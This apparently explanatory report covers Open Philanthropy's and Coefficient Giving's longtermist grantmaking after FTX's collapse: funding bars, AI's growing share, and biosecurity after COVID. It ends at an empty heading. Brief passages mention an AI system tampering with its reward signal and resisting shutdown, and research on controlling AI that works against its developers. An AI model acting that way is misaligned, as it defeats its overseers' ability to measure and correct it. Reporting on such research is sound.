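
Open Philanthropy had never received donations from FTX, but within days of the collapse in November 2022, Karnofsky announced that it would pause most new commitments across all three of its longtermist programmes. The pause would give it time to work out how far to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would make a grant. Staff could still make urgent grants that were very likely to pass a higher bar, especially small ones, and Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises.

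Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost money, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It assessed the applications by its usual longtermist standard but gave some weight to keeping projects stable, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. It later reported that the call for applications had led to strong opportunities across its work on catastrophic risks.

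The call was open only to grantees working on AI, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. These areas had received about $84 million of the fund's $132 million. Some other grantees, such as those running talent programmes, could probably apply as field-builders. A group working on economic growth had no obvious place in the call, so some of the extra breadth was likely to disappear when the fund collapsed.

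Open Philanthropy could instead have promised to cover any clawbacks. Grantees could then have kept working with the money they had, and Open Philanthropy would have paid only if someone demanded it back. But the promise might have prompted more demands, because creditors have more reason to pursue a small nonprofit if a wealthy foundation will pay. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer such a guarantee.

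### Ranking old grants to find the new bar

Open Philanthropy ended its pause around the turn of the year. About a month later, Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how it had set its new funding bar.

Each team leader ranked the grants the team had made over the previous 18 months by asking which of two grants Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. The leaders relied on rough estimates of impact and their own intuition. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first $1 million might do much more good than its next. Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list, added some grants by FTX-linked funders and divided the list into tiers. He mostly deferred to the team leaders, but each had ranked only one team's grants, so comparing an AI grant with a biosecurity grant, for example, depended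 heavily on his own judgment.

He then needed a budget. If money earns a yearly return of r after inflation, a funder that wants to spend it all in n years can spend this fraction of the original sum each year:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A fund that earns 5% a year can spend about 8% of its starting capital annually if it spends everything over 20 years, or 5.5% over 50 years. Karnofsky considered this difference fairly small, although the 20-year plan allows nearly 50% more spending each year.

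His budget also depended on the share of Open Philanthropy's money that would go to longtermist work. That share had been about 30% up to the end of 2022, and he assumed it would be 30% to 50% in the future. For a hypothetical $10 billion fortune, a 20-year plan would allow longtermist grants of $240 million a year at 30% and $400 million at 50%. The share he assumed therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between 20 and 50 years.

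Karnofsky looked at what Open Philanthropy would have spent if it had funded everything down to each tier. He and his colleagues agreed, with what he called a heavy dose of intuition, to fund tier 4 and better. They would fund tier 5 only in some circumstances, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. The results were:

- about 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in the 18 months would have reached tier 4 or better;
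- about 70% would have reached tier 5 or better;
- Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have passed the new bar.

For every $100 million of old grants, staff would now make $40 million without hesitation, reject $30 million and approve perhaps half of the remaining $30 million. Karnofsky did not think the grants that would now be rejected had been bad, as they had passed the old bar, when there was more money and less competition for it.

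The new policy was cautious. Open Philanthropy could have roughly doubled its longtermist spending before it was on course to use up the money in 20 years. At a 5% return, that implies spending about 4% of the money a year, so the fund would have kept growing.

Some readers wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers. One, who helped start new charities, said people were more hesitant to found a biosecurity group than a global health charity because they could not tell what would get funded. Others replied that the public would treat a quick ranking of grants as a verdict on whole organisations. A few grantees, including the research group Rethink Priorities, volunteered to have their own tiers published. Karnofsky gave little public detail about where the bar was, because he had defined it by comparison with particular grants that only his staff knew well.

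### A bar based on budget or on value

Karnofsky based his bar for grants on a spending plan, though in principle he would have preferred the "last dollar" test from his 2018 plan, which compares each grant with the least valuable one that Open Philanthropy would otherwise ever make.

An example shows why the two methods can give different answers. A funder has budgeted $100 million for the year and can choose among these projects:

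| Projects | Cost | Good per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60M | 10 units |
| B | $40M | 6 units |
| C | $50M | 4 units |

With a budget-based bar, the funder supports A and B, then stops. It only needs to know that A is better than B and B is better than C. With a value-based bar, it also needs to know what the money could do later. If its last grant would otherwise produce 3 units per million, it should fund all three and spend $150 million. If its last grant would produce 7 units per million, it should fund only A and save $40 million.

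The methods could also have led to different responses to FTX's collapse. A funder with fixed spending could support projects that had lost FTX money only by turning down weaker ones. A funder that used a value-based bar and expected new donors soon might have spent more immediately, while good projects were unusually short of money. But Karnofsky expected good opportunities to grow faster than the available money over the next few years, which is a reason to save instead.

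He had seen several attempts to calculate a value-based bar, but trusted none of them enough to overrule his informal judgment. That is understandable, because the calculation requires estimating how much good unknown grants will do decades from now. The budget-based method relies on similar but less visible guesses. For example, a funder that plans to spend its money over 20 years has already assumed something about how useful the money will be in year 19.

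### Three reasons for a higher bar

Karnofsky blamed the higher bar on the loss of FTX money, a fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets and the growth of the field.

FTX's collapse left many good projects without a funder. The Future Fund had awarded $160 million in about six months, roughly as much as Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants for the whole year, according to an incomplete list. FTX had also affected Open Philanthropy's funding standards before the collapse. In his review of 2023, Berger recalled that resources had seemed abundant when Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, and that this had lowered its standards. Open Philanthropy later asked for the building to be sold. When it raised its standards after November 2022, it was therefore partly returning to earlier ones.

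Open Philanthropy had less money for everything after its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz owned so much Meta stock. By the time of the review, the assets had recovered to about three-quarters of their earlier value.

The Future Fund gave almost nothing to global health, yet Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its cost-effectiveness bar there too. In its review, Open Philanthropy cited the fall in assets as a main reason, so the longtermist bar would probably have risen even if FTX had survived. The comparison is imperfect, because other factors also affected the global health bar and Open Philanthropy had no common unit for measuring the two.

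The field's growth made competition for funding tougher regardless of what happened to either fortune. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of catastrophic-risk projects above its bar had been growing by around 50% a year. With a fixed budget, one year of such growth would let it fund only the best two-thirds of the projects that would previously have passed. That two-thirds is much of the way down to Karnofsky's 55%, though his budget was not really fixed.

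No published figures show how much each factor contributed to the higher bar. Meta's recovery could make up for some of the lost assets, but the Future Fund was gone and the field was still growing. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar after its assets began to recover.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose to expand

In late 2022 Open Philanthropy began an internal review of how Moskovitz and Tuna should divide their money between catastrophic risks and its other main portfolio, Global Health and Wellbeing. The review favoured giving more to catastrophic risks if staff could find good enough grants. Berger reported in early 2024 that, as a result, Open Philanthropy planned to keep the higher bar for grants and roughly double catastrophic-risk spending over the next few years.

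FTX's collapse gave Open Philanthropy a reason to give more as well as a reason to be stricter. The Future Fund had been paying for many of the best projects, so after it closed, an extra dollar from Open Philanthropy could support something better than before. Berger also thought it was now clearer that AI was likely to have a vast effect on society within a few decades, and that Open Philanthropy's early start had put it in a strong position to help.

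A funder can raise its bar and double its budget if the field grows fast enough. Suppose $55 million of every $100 million in old grants passes the new bar, and the supply of such projects grows by 50% a year. That supply reaches $124 million after two years and $200 million after a little more than three. The plan therefore depended on continued growth, and Berger had early evidence that growth might be slowing.

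If it did stop, Open Philanthropy would have to lower its bar or move the money to other causes, and had not decided which. It intended to review the split again before the end of 2026. Meanwhile, it cut its planned donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, but planned to maintain or expand its own programmes in areas such as global health research and animal welfare.

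Berger thought Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its catastrophic-risk work. In 2023 it held a large hiring round, but its grants in this area hardly grew. Its reported funding for AI, field-building and biosecurity then roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

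## Why did AI's share grow?

AI's share of longtermist giving rose mostly before 2024, but the largest dollar increases came afterwards. A good reason to spend more on AI in 2025 may therefore not explain the earlier growth in its share.

### The 2016 case

Few people worked on AI risk when Open Philanthropy took an interest in it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, at about $1 million each.

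In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would put the probability at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. AI could meet his detailed definition by, for example, doing the work of most full-time jobs that existed in 2016 at about the cost of employing people.

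Karnofsky based the estimate mostly on private conversations. His colleague Muehlhauser had studied what was known about AI timelines, but Karnofsky found little in the surveys and trends to rely on. In the survey he thought most useful, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that people had answered without much thought. He put more weight on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends of his, and he warned that they were not a representative sample.

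In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky then applied Open Philanthropy's three tests: importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought AI was unusually important because people could misuse it or lose control of it on a global scale. He considered it neglected because the only other large private donor he knew of, Elon Musk, had turned most of his attention to OpenAI. His main doubt had long been tractability, because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile.

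He changed his mind about tractability for two reasons. If transformative AI came within 20 years, it was more likely to resemble existing systems, so research on those systems would still apply. He had also heard of specific problems that researchers could start working on. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward might tamper with the signal that measures the reward, and then try to avoid being switched off.

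Early money mattered because research fields grow slowly and need steady support. Karnofsky therefore considered even a 20-year window urgent for a philanthropist. If the chance of transformative AI in that time had been negligible, he would still have kept AI as a focus area but given it lower priority. In 2016, the extra priority mainly meant senior staff time, because he was not sure there were any very large grants to make.

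### Timelines and what the funder did next

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy until 2025, made more detailed forecasts. In a 2020 draft report, she used the human brain and biological evolution as reference points to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative system, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, meaning she thought transformative AI was as likely to arrive before then as after. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. Karnofsky's estimate, which Open Philanthropy later restated as at least 10% by 2036, is compatible with either date.

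| Date | Published view | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | At least a 10% chance by 2036 | AI gets more senior staff time than other causes |
| 2020 | Cotra's median is about 2050 | Some large multi-year grants, such as $11M for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 |
| August 2022 | Cotra's median is about 2040 | Most new commitments pause in November, and AI safety grants fall from $72M to $46M in 2023 |
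| March 2024 | Berger expects AI to have larger effects than he used to | Open Philanthropy plans to double catastrophic-risk giving over several years |
| March 2025 | Timelines seem to have shortened | AI safety, security and field-building rise from $168M to $351M |
| September 2026 | Transformative AI may arrive within a few years | Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1B to the same work that year |

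Open Philanthropy publicly linked its 2016 priorities to its AI timelines. Any link between Cotra's forecasts and later grants is an inference, and the 2022 forecast doesn't fit it well. Her median estimate moved ten years closer that year, but AI giving fell by more than a third the next year, after FTX's collapse and a fall in Open Philanthropy's assets had made Open Philanthropy more cautious.

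Cotra also managed the technical AI safety grants for a time. She gave this up in 2024 to track AI progress and plan for the possibility that transformative AI was only a few years away. In Open Philanthropy's review, Berger said that year's technical spending had been too slow, because it had been hard to hire senior staff and earlier technical grants had been disappointing. Expecting transformative AI soon was evidently not enough to make the programme spend quickly when it lacked staff and confidence in the projects.

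The evidence is better from 2025 onward. In the same review, Berger said it was an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster because of shorter timelines. A year later, he reported that Good Ventures was eager to speed up. In September 2026, Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, listed shorter timelines first among the reasons its AI work was urgent.

Berger's own views had changed a good deal. He had spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and US policy, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that continued fast progress increasingly looked like the default, though he noted that extending recent trends in this way can also drive bubbles.

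### Did something else drive the growth?

AI funding did not grow faster than biosecurity funding after 2024, as it should have if shorter timelines explained AI's share. Biosecurity funding also doubled in 2025, and Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to it by September 2026. If that reached $200 million by the end of the year and AI safety, security and field-building received $1 billion, AI's share of the combined money would be 83%, about the same as in 2025. Shorter timelines might have raised biosecurity funding too, because advanced AI could help people design pathogens, but that would not explain a larger share for AI.

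Open Philanthropy began reviewing how to split its money in late 2022, closer to the years when the share rose. It attributed the review to a fall in assets, world events, and growth in the number of catastrophic-risk projects it could fund. Most of the arguments from the review favoured catastrophic risks in general over global health.

One of these arguments concerned the fall in assets. Open Philanthropy thought many global health grants were close to its funding bar, so raising the bar slightly would exclude a lot of them. Catastrophic-risk grants varied more in value, and the best were far enough above the bar to pass anyway.

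The collapse of FTX provided another argument for funding AI. Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, so after the collapse it cut its estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. It usually assumes that the good a field does rises with the logarithm of its funding, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to total funding. Halving the total therefore doubles what the next dollar achieves. This argument supports funding biosecurity as much as AI.

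Only the argument about AI's new prominence favoured AI in particular. Berger thought that new laws, international meetings and government AI safety institutes had made AI's risks easier to reduce. News coverage of the risks had grown, but other philanthropists still gave little to address them.

#### Public attention after ChatGPT

Public attention alone does not explain the timing well. It surged in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell. AI grants rose in 2024, even though Berger saw less appetite among policymakers that year, when California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill and the US Senate produced no meaningful legislation.

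Progress in AI had a clearer effect, after a delay. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited two kinds of research proposals "in light of surprisingly rapid progress" in language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. One kind was for benchmarks (standard tests) of AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. In 2024 the technical team spent roughly $25 million on such benchmarks, about half of its total spending.

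#### Better projects and more staff

By early 2025, staff at Coefficient Giving thought that more capable models had made it possible to test ideas about AI safety by experiment. The organization said the field had previously lacked useful lines of research, but was now mainly short of money and talent.

If shorter timelines had simply made AI more urgent, one would expect training and security grants to have grown along with technical research. If experiments had become more useful, technical research should have grown fastest, and it did. It rose 3.4-fold in 2025, while security and field-building together rose 1.6-fold. Part of the difference was a recovery from 2024, when a search for a senior technical grantmaker failed.

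Staff shortages had been building for years. Open Philanthropy reported that its catastrophic-risk grantmaking grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while its programme staff only doubled. The sevenfold figure is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' estimate that Open Philanthropy gave these causes about $90 million a year in 2017–2019. Seven times that is $630 million, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy recommended for all causes in 2022 (just over $650 million). Perhaps 2019 was an unusually low year. Even so, Open Philanthropy clearly had more money per grantmaker than before, and hiring may explain some of the later growth.

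The field could also absorb much more money than in 2015, partly because Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations that later asked for large grants. It now also encourages some of them to plan bigger budgets. EA Funds likewise cited a lack of opportunities in other causes when it focused the LTFF's successor on AI. A cause that receives little early funding is less likely to have organisations ready for a large grant ten years later.

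#### Donors, staff and the size of the budget

People at Open Philanthropy had strong personal interests in AI. Karnofsky stepped down as head of Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work on AI safety full-time. The organization said Moskovitz and Tuna had become more involved, so some decisions staff used to make alone would now reflect the couple's views. But Berger, who took over from Karnofsky, came from the global health side and needed persuading. Cotra and two other long-serving specialists in AI strategy left in 2025, the year AI funding doubled.

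The budget grew as well. In an interview published by Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were nearly giving fast enough to spend down their fortune. More money made it easier to fund AI, but AI also took a larger share of the total. AI safety, security and field-building made up about a quarter of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024 and about a third in 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, which would make AI's share about half.

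Shorter timelines are a good explanation for why AI funding grew so fast relative to global health in 2025 and 2026, and Coefficient Giving itself gives this explanation. Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority in 2016, and the years it then spent creating organisations it could fund, better explain the earlier rise in AI's share of longtermist money. This second explanation is an inference, because Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the 2022–2023 review do not directly compare AI with biosecurity.

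### What the money bought

In the early years, Open Philanthropy mostly paid for training programmes and new research centres, and gave them freedom to explore. Berger recalled that the field lacked talent and a clear strategy. By 2022, the largest AI grants were for alignment projects and research on AI trends. In 2024, technical funding shifted heavily towards benchmarks, which the US and UK governments and some AI companies used to check whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics.

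Technical research then expanded quickly. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in several areas and planned to spend at least $40 million on them over a few months. It made more than 200 technical grants that year, averaging less than $800,000, though some were far larger. Smith reported that Redwood Research received $36 million in November.

These are four of Coefficient Giving's largest AI commitments:

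| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | Alignment research at a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving |
| Redwood Research | Over $70M for two years | Methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they work against their developers |
| Epoch AI | $68M for three years | Data and forecasts on AI progress, and research on its economic effects |
| Kairos | $50M for two years | Student groups, training and new organisations |

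The Resolution grant is slightly more than Coefficient Giving spent on all technical AI safety in 2025. It is about 80 times the combined 2015 budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

The other grants show that the growth extended beyond technical research. Epoch's grant is worth about $23 million a year, and Coefficient Giving says the full grant is more than double what Epoch received over the previous four years. Epoch's yearly support has therefore risen at least 2.7-fold. Kairos, founded in 2024, called its grant one of Coefficient Giving's largest commitments to AI safety field-building.

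Spending on governance and policy is harder to track. In 2024 Open Philanthropy made its first open call for governance proposals, covering six subjects, and it supported work on national policy, company rules and international cooperation. But it did not mention policy in its totals for 2024 and 2025, and Good Ventures would not fund some politically sensitive groups. The dollar figures may therefore understate how much staff wanted to spend on policy.

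Open Philanthropy's work on AI security started late. It had recognised early on that thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, but for years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for preventing this. By March 2025 it had made a number of security grants and planned to make more. It reports security together with field-building, so outsiders can't tell how much its security funding grew.

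Other funders also supported some of the same organisations. The research group FAR.AI reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its funding commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the SFF and two others.

### The expansion of 2026

Coefficient Giving's two relevant public funds awarded about $409 million in 2025, and Manifund reports that the organisation planned to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. In March 2026, Berger was still unsure that AI giving would rise dramatically. He wanted some grantmakers to spend time starting organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028, even if this meant granting less money at first.

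By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building alone. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Little of this appeared in the public record. Manifund found 2026 grants worth about $287 million on the two funds' lists. Three large grants missing from those lists bring the total to about $527 million.

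Besides shorter timelines, Oehlsen's main reason for moving faster was that many new donors might soon arrive. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she thought money would be worth more to them now than in two years. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to about $40 billion.

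Coefficient Giving also made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after they first spoke to him. He is setting up an institute to interest other mathematicians in AI safety. A team led by Claire Zabel is planning in case transformative AI arrives within a few years, while other teams prepare for a wider range of dates.

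### Did the money outrun the projects?

There are good reasons to worry that it did. The funder had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants, and it was now making larger ones with less time to investigate them. It was also encouraging some grantees to ask for more money.

Oehlsen replied that staff would keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, and that not every organisation should grow. Staff had cut approval steps mainly for grants clearly above the bar. She also said that a staff shortage was limiting Coefficient Giving's impact more than anything else, which suggests that good projects were still waiting. Berger had gone further in 2025, when he said the mistake had been to expand too slowly, although he added that the results of the expansion were not yet known.

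Berger's favourite example of an early success is MATS, which began as a summer programme with five fellows, funded by a $250,000 grant, and grew into a major source of AI safety researchers. Its growth is good evidence for making many small, speculative grants, but much weaker evidence that a new organisation can use $160 million well.

Planning for a wave of new donors is also risky. Open Philanthropy had counted on FTX's money and had to raise its bar for funding when that money disappeared. Oehlsen acknowledged that nobody knows how much new money will come or when. If it doesn't come, organisations that have doubled or tripled in size will depend even more on Coefficient Giving.

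Other critics think Open Philanthropy has followed a fashionable fear of AI. Smith reports that its ties to effective altruism have made it a target for people in the AI industry who consider safety concerns overstated. After ChatGPT was released, journalists also asked whether it had too much influence on AI policy. Open Philanthropy answered that it wanted more funders to join and that its grantees disagreed with one another. For example, some had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while the think tank RAND had reported that the models available at the time did not increase the risk.

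AI safety was hardly fashionable when Open Philanthropy began funding it, seven years before ChatGPT. Fashion could still have influenced its later decisions, especially since part of the case for spending more is that AI companies are growing rapidly. Coefficient Giving has tried to remove one financial incentive. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default donate their stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they do not profit from policies their grantees support.

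## How did biosecurity funding change after COVID-19?

The pandemic brought no lasting rise in longtermist giving to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, less than the roughly $41 million a year that all longtermist donors together had given before 2020. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants grew quickly only in 2025 and 2026. By then, its staff feared that AI was making it easier to cause an engineered pandemic.

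### The case for preparing for the worst

Health agencies mostly prepare for outbreaks like COVID-19, which killed tens of millions of people. Longtermist funders worry more about pathogens engineered to be far worse than natural ones, because these could kill almost everyone and leave humanity no future. In 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours that the chance of a biological catastrophe threatening human survival within our lifetimes was something like 1% to 3%. He also cited a Center for Global Development estimate of about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID in the next 25 years.

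If another COVID would kill 20 million people, a 50% chance of one means 10 million expected deaths. A 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million, counting only the eight billion people alive today. If the chance of extinction is only 0.1%, the expected toll falls to 8 million, and the case for prioritizing the worst disasters depends on how much future generations count. Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1% to 3% is a judgment with no track record to check it against.

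As evidence, Snyder-Beattie cited the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of scientists in the 1970s and 1980s and bred plague resistant to 16 kinds of antibiotics. A common objection is that no state would release a contagious weapon that could come back and kill its own people. He thought this a strong argument, but noted that the Soviet programme invested heavily in smallpox anyway. Another objection is that very deadly diseases burn out because they kill people before they can spread, but a disease that spreads for years before it kills, as HIV does, would not burn out this way.

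Attacking is also cheaper than defending. The United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after the attacks of September 2001, while a researcher later made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. When defence costs 10,000 times as much as attack, a government can't afford to stockpile a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might make.

### The portfolio before 2020

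One of Open Philanthropy's largest early biosecurity grants also paid for much ordinary preparedness. In January 2017, it gave $16 million over three years to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a US think tank (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2017). The center planned to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on general health security. Open Philanthropy accepted this because ordinary and catastrophic outbreaks would require many of the same systems, such as disease surveillance and the distribution of medicines.

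The grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, but Open Philanthropy expected the center's yearly budget to grow by only $2.7 million, from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Roughly half of the grant would replace other income. About $1.5 million a year would let staff stop taking on projects they considered less important, and $1.3 million would partly replace money from the center's former host. The center had relied heavily on US government grants and contracts, and Open Philanthropy hoped the center would give more candid advice if it relied on them less.

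In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave the center a larger grant of $19.5 million. One of its first longtermist grants had gone to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. The panel, later renamed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, lobbied for better US policy and received another $2.97 million in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, focused more on international arrangements. In 2019 its biosecurity team hosted a meeting on new ways to prevent global biological catastrophes.

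### What the pandemic changed

Open Philanthropy's emergency grants were small by comparison. In May 2020 it gave NTI $500,000 for its COVID work, which could include an online guide for local officials. It also gave the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a report on the pandemic's lessons, with recommendations for the next one. By early 2022, Open Philanthropy had also listed biosecurity grants of $200,000 for the Good Forever Foundation's COVID work and $2.9 million for a Nigerian trial of smaller vaccine doses. These four grants total $3.9 million, less than a quarter of the 2017 Johns Hopkins grant.

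Some COVID-19 funding does not appear under biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $1.3 million to track infections in the Bay Area and evaluate rapid antibody tests. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Research on Rapid COVID-19 Serology Testing* shows that the funder classed the grant as scientific research.

The programme's total giving probably fell after 2019. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* puts the programme's lifetime grants at a little over $260 million. If that figure runs to the end of 2025, subtracting the $95 million granted in 2024 and 2025 leaves $165 million for earlier years. If Open Philanthropy supplied $30 million of the $41 million a year that biosecurity received in 2017–2019, it gave at most about $19 million a year from 2020 to 2023. This is only moderate evidence, because there would be no fall if Open Philanthropy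 supplied less than $24 million a year before the pandemic, or if the lifetime total leaves out many recent grants.

Governments were meanwhile spending vast sums on COVID vaccines, tests and treatments. By Open Philanthropy's criteria, that made pandemics in general less neglected. But advocacy is also more useful when governments are paying attention. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the Johns Hopkins center in 2017, it thought the center had influenced policy most in the years around the 2001 anthrax attacks, when officials cared about biological threats, and that its influence had been less clear since.

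Public money also did little to change Snyder-Beattie's main reason for working on biosecurity. Many people worked in the field, but he thought that even in 2025 fewer than 100 worked full-time on strategies that covered the worst cases. The pandemic also lowered his opinion of governments. He had assumed that US health officials would handle an outbreak well. When he called lobbyists in February 2020, some told him not to cry wolf.

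### Money arrives and disappears

The largest new source of money was the FTX Future Fund, which awarded about $30 million to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophe in the first half of 2022, two years into the pandemic. This was roughly twice what Open Philanthropy's database showed for the same months. Snyder-Beattie and Alley had already described several large projects in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, beginning with a center for early detection. They thought most of them could reduce catastrophic biological risk by 1% or more, but warned that they had not investigated the details thoroughly. The 1% is a relative reduction, so if the original risk is 2%, it falls by 0.02 percentage points, which is still worth 1.6 million expected lives among people alive today.

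FTX's collapse that November left what Open Philanthropy called a sizable funding gap in pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy did not make much larger grants to fill it. In 2023 it renewed its support for the Johns Hopkins center with $10 million over three years (Open Philanthropy), or $3.3 million a year, down from $5.3 million in 2017. It also funded work on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that might kill germs in the air of occupied rooms without harming people. Open Philanthropy spent $165,000 on an event where several dozen experts would plan research on the technology, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2023)*. Later that year it gave $400,000 for work on far-UVC, disease surveillance and better protective equipment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Convergent Research — Biosecurity Projects*.

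Other funders helped start new institutions. Devex's *New firm to fight biosecurity threats* reported the launch of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that tries to prevent the misuse of biological research. It grew out of NTI in February 2024 with $3 million from Founders Pledge, according to Longterm Wiki, and soon released free software that DNA manufacturers can use to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen.

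A specialist funder, Sentinel Bio, appeared in the same year. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) called it "a new philanthropic fund launching soon" but did not say who was financing it. Sentinel and the Global Health Security Fund were among the founding signatories of the compact, which builds safety checks into decisions about which biological research to fund.

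Sentinel also advises other donors. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*, an outside donor gave the Johns Hopkins center $1,076,000 on Sentinel's recommendation. Someone compiling grant data could list that money under Sentinel, under the donor or nowhere, which makes Sentinel's size hard to judge.

### Defences against any pathogen

By 2025 Snyder-Beattie had turned the earlier list into a plan. His essay *The Four Pillars* proposes protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medicines developed quickly once scientists have identified the threat. The first three are supposed to work against any pathogen and keep society running until the medicines are ready. The forum post *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* had similarly argued that prevention will eventually fail and that in the worst cases vaccines will come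 too late.

Reusable rubber respirators are the simplest example. Snyder-Beattie said that a good one lets through about 1% of particles, works for six months without a new filter and keeps for 20 years in storage. If it also filters the wearer's breath, two people wearing them cut the particles passing between them by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100), which he thought would stop even measles.

The obvious objection to the plan is that masks did not stop COVID. Snyder-Beattie replied that there had been too few good masks, and that people would have been more willing to wear them against a deadlier disease. A funder can fix the shortage with a stockpile, but the plan also depends on the second claim, which is a guess about behaviour.

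For detection, Open Philanthropy backed SecureBio, a research group that looks for signs of new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in samples. This method can detect pathogens that no one knew to look for. In November 2024, the group received $4 million over three years (Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support*), and in February 2025 it received another $3.43 million to expand its sequencing and develop early-warning systems (Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*).

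Physical defences were still mostly at the planning stage in 2025. Most of the programme's budget that year went to prevention, such as DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. The respirator project had about three full-time staff, and nobody worked full-time on stockpiling glycols, cheap chemicals that can disinfect indoor air as a vapour. *The Four Pillars* estimates that widespread protection from the first three pillars might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. One billion dollars is about 15 times what Coefficient Giving gave to biosecurity in 2025, but no more than it expected to commit to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026.

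Prevention had one apparent success, concerning mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could infect people, animals and plants. In 2024 a grantee, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, worked with more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, on a warning in the journal Science and a 300-page technical report (Open Philanthropy). Most of the scientists who had wanted to build such bacteria turned against the idea.

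Snyder-Beattie thought this had cut the risk by "a factor of two, factor of four", from 1% or 2% to perhaps 0.25%. Those percentages imply a factor of four to eight, so he was clearly speaking loosely. He was also assessing work that his own programme had funded. Even a much smaller reduction would make the grants look like very good value.

Priorities then shifted again. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists protective equipment, air filters, disinfectant vapours, DNA screening, AI safeguards and rules for mirror life among its core interests. It moves far-UVC and detection by sequencing outside the core, where applicants were much less likely to get money, but gives no reason. One likely reason is that Coefficient Giving favoured tools that people could deploy at scale and on short notice. It may also have wanted governments to pay for detection, since it still offered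 to fund advocacy for government funding of detection.

### How AI changed the case

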